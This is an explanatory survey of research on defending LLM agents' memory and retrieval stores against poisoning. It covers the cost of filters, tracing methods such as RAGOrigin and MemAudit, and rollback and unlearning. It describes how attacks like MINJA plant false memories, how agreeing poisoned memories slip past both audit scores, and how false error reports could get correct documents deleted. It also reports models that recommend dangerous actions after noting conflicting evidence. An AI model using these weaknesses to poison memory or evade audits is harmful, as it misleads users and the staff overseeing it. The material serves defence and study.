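Most studies of memory defences measure how many attacks the defences stop, but nearly all the text in a working system is harmless. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, therefore measured four defences without any attacks. The tests used five long conversations and 255 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory, with three runs of each setup.

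Two defences made no extra model calls. Sanitisation blocked messages that matched eight patterns typical of injected commands, and the provenance check blocked messages that didn't come from the user. The other two called the agent's own model. Anomaly detection judged each message before the agent could store anything from it, while the reranker judged each memory retrieved for a question.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra tokens | Harmless items withheld |
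| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% of messages |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0% of messages |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking one message changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards. Chance differences between memory stores were large. Under the provenance check, which never blocked anything, one conversation's score still moved by 9 points.

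The provenance check could not block anything, because the benchmark doesn't record where messages came from and the test treated them all as the user's. The test therefore didn't measure how much useful text the check would block at a support desk, where most of that text comes from outside.

The accuracy figures don't fully reflect how often the reranker withheld useful evidence. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but the system retrieved ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two contained text that gave a good reason to drop them. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the answer changed from right to wrong. The reranker received neither the question nor the message each memory came from, which may explain many of its mistakes.

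An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the reranker setup used a different answering model from the setup without defences. Changing the model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and Bhowmik could not distinguish the remaining 1.5 from zero. A company that tests a new filter and a new model together could also attribute the model's effect to the filter.

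Other defences can have much larger drawbacks. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in which one detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. The drawbacks in the table are small, but they were measured with one small model and simple versions of each defence, so a stricter filter may have larger ones.

### Why noticing a problem is not enough

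Instead of using a filter, a pipeline can prompt the answering model to check for suspicious or conflicting documents. This takes little extra computation, but a model can detect a conflict and still give bad advice. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-turn conversations about subjects such as health and finance. At each turn, the system retrieved five documents and kept them in the model's context. Some were misleading. The third turn asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and the fourth asked for a recommendation.

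The four main models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. When people labelled the responses, recommendations were about equally likely to be dangerous whether or not the model had acknowledged that the evidence conflicted, with a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points for any model. In a typical failure, the model acknowledged the conflict and then recommended the dangerous action anyway.

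Prompts that encouraged caution made models mention conflicts more often, but did not reliably make them safer. When the prompt explicitly allowed it to express uncertainty, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of dangerous recommendations fell from 15% to 8%, according to human labels. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B acknowledged conflicts in 92% of cases, up from 24%, but an automated judge rated 47% of its recommendations as dangerous, up from 39%.

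The automated rates are unreliable because the judges labeled two to four times more responses dangerous than people did, partly by mistaking discussion of a risk for bad advice. Yu and colleagues therefore present their study as a qualitative diagnosis. They also used synthetic conversations and tested no recent large models. GPT-4o gave almost no dangerous recommendations under the ordinary prompt.

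Still, the human labels are a good reason not to rely on a warning alone. If a check at retrieval finds a suspicious summary, the system should remove it before the model answers. Yu and colleagues tested policies that changed which documents stayed in the context, though they did not compare removal with a warning. One policy reduced dangerous recommendations by 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 29% for Llama-3-8B, according to the automated judge's ratings. Another helped the smallest model but made Llama and Mistral worse.

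### RAGOrigin

Suppose a customer reports that the assistant sent her to a false password page. Staff now have a question $q$ and a wrong answer $r$, and they need to find the stored texts responsible. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, developed a method for this called RAGOrigin:

1. Narrow the search. The method ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. It asks the model the question with one group at a time and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops when half of the groups tried so far have not produced that answer.
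2. Score each text in those groups. One score is the similarity between the text's embedding and the question's. The other two come from a small language model and measure how probable the text makes the question and how probable it makes the wrong answer. The method puts the three scores on the same scale and averages them.
3. Split the texts into two clusters by score. The method labels the cluster with the higher average as poisoned.

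If the first group produces the false address and the second doesn't, the search stops after ten texts. If the first two groups produce it and the next two don't, the search stops after 20. Searching beyond the retrieved texts matters because a poisoned text ranked sixth would take effect as soon as staff deleted one of the first five.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine attacks and five stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts it examined and missed at most 1% of the poisoned ones. After they deleted the flagged texts, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of questions. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

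These error rates would produce far more false alarms in a sweep of millions of texts than they do here. If the method examines only ten texts, five of them poisoned, it produces about one false alarm in every seven investigations.

The low error rates apply only when poison caused the wrong answer. Because the method always divides the texts into two clusters, it will label some as poisoned even if the model made a mistake on its own. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report errors honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong so that staff delete the document behind it. Staff should confirm the error against the manuals before they delete anything.

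### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, address the same problem for agent memory. Their method starts from one or more harmful events and gives each memory two scores. The first measures what happens when the agent repeats the task without that memory:

$$\text{influence}(m) = h(\text{original output}) - h(\text{output without } m),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. If removing the memory prevents the harm, its influence is 1. As in DriftGuard, this takes one rerun for every retrieved memory, but only after an alarm.

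The second score measures how strongly a memory contradicts others with a similar meaning. The method puts both scores on the same scale, adds them with weights of 0.6 for influence and 0.4 for contradiction, and removes the memories with the highest totals. Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, the attack that plants false memories through ordinary queries. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after removal.

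| Task | Model | Before | Influence only | Contradiction only | Both scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Question answering | DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

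(For DeepSeek on question answering, the paper gives 10% here but 0% in another table for the same share of poison.)

The method depends heavily on the weight given to influence. When Tan and colleagues set it to 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the attack still succeeded between 19% and 40% of the time. A company would have to find the right weight for its own memory, perhaps by planting test attacks in a copy of it. Attack success rates don't show how many harmless memories the method removed.

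The method also fails suddenly as the share of poison grows. On question answering, it stopped the attack when 20% of the memories were poisoned, but at 25% the attack succeeded 40% to 70% of the time. On the shopping task, the attack's success rate was 0% when 15% of the memories were poisoned and 80% to 87% when 24% were.

Both scores stop working when poisoned memories support the same false answer. If there are two such memories, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an influence of 0. They also agree with each other, which makes them look less contradictory. Checks based on different evidence can therefore fail together. Few stores will have a quarter of their contents poisoned, but a quarter of the summaries on one rare topic could be.

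### Rollback and derived entries

For a store with that much poison, Tan and colleagues suggest stronger measures such as a rollback, which returns the store to an earlier state. This requires a snapshot from before the attack, so the company needs to know when the attack began. If staff discover an attack after 30 days, restoring the snapshot from the day before it began deletes 300,000 summaries, nearly all of them correct. The company would then have to regenerate them from the tickets.

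Selective removal keeps the good summaries, but staff have to find every bad one. Deletion works well when they know which entry caused a poisoned answer. When Gao deleted the known poisoned entry and reran the retrieval, more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean at each of the three attack levels tested.

The false claim may also survive in later entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring contamination back after an apparent cleanup. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends measuring a rollback against all the derived items that staff have found, not just the entry first reported. A rollback can score perfectly on this measure and still miss items that staff didn't find.

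Records of each summary's sources make this search much easier. Munirathinam reports that the field that records an entry's origin was the most useful feature for recovering a poisoned store, although the benchmark was the author's own. Without such records, staff can at least search for the false address.

Deleting the bad entries may not restore a correct answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that misread the name of a button. It saved the observation, derived a factual statement from it and condensed that into a short answer. Methods that only deleted these three memories left the agent without the right name. The agent recovered it after the repair system replayed the original task and generated new versions of all three. This was a single case, but deletion could also leave the support desk without a correct answer if the false summary was the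 only one on its topic.

Agents often fail to make such repairs themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned the memories of agents across 310 cases and 24 configurations, then gave the agents a general prompt to clean up. A repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the poison and kept every harmless memory it needed. Agents succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Replacing an agent's built-in memory system with another changed the success rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

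The support company could handle the false password address in this order:

1. Quarantine the summary and every entry derived from it, so that customers stop receiving the address while staff investigate.
2. Mark the false claim in the original ticket. Otherwise, the assistant could repeat it the next time it summarises the ticket.
3. Delete the bad entries, generate replacements from correct sources and rebuild the index.
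4. Ask the customer's question again in several different wordings.

### When a model has already learned the material

If the false summary was also in a fine-tuning corpus, the company has to restore an earlier model version or retrain. Restoring is quicker, but it works only if the company kept that version and knows which examples each version was trained on.

How well retraining works depends on how many of the poisoned examples staff find. If the corpus contained 300 and staff found 200, the remaining 100 could still teach the new model the same behaviour. Staff should therefore test the retrained model for that behaviour before they use it.

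Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch. It would save a lot of computation, but it does not yet reliably remove the effects of poisoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues on several attacks and model types. Existing methods often failed to remove the harmful behaviour, even though every example they were given to unlearn was poisoned.

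Unlearning works even less well when staff have found only some of the poison. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly once the identified share falls below 80%. In the example above, staff found only 67%. Even when all the poisoned examples were known, *MUBox* (2025) found that the effectiveness of unlearning on image classifiers varied widely with the type of attack and the setting.

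Replacing the model also doesn't correct what it has already written. It may have repeated the false address in new summaries and in training examples for the next version. The company has to find everything this model version wrote on the subject, check it against the manuals and keep it out of the next training run until someone has approved it.
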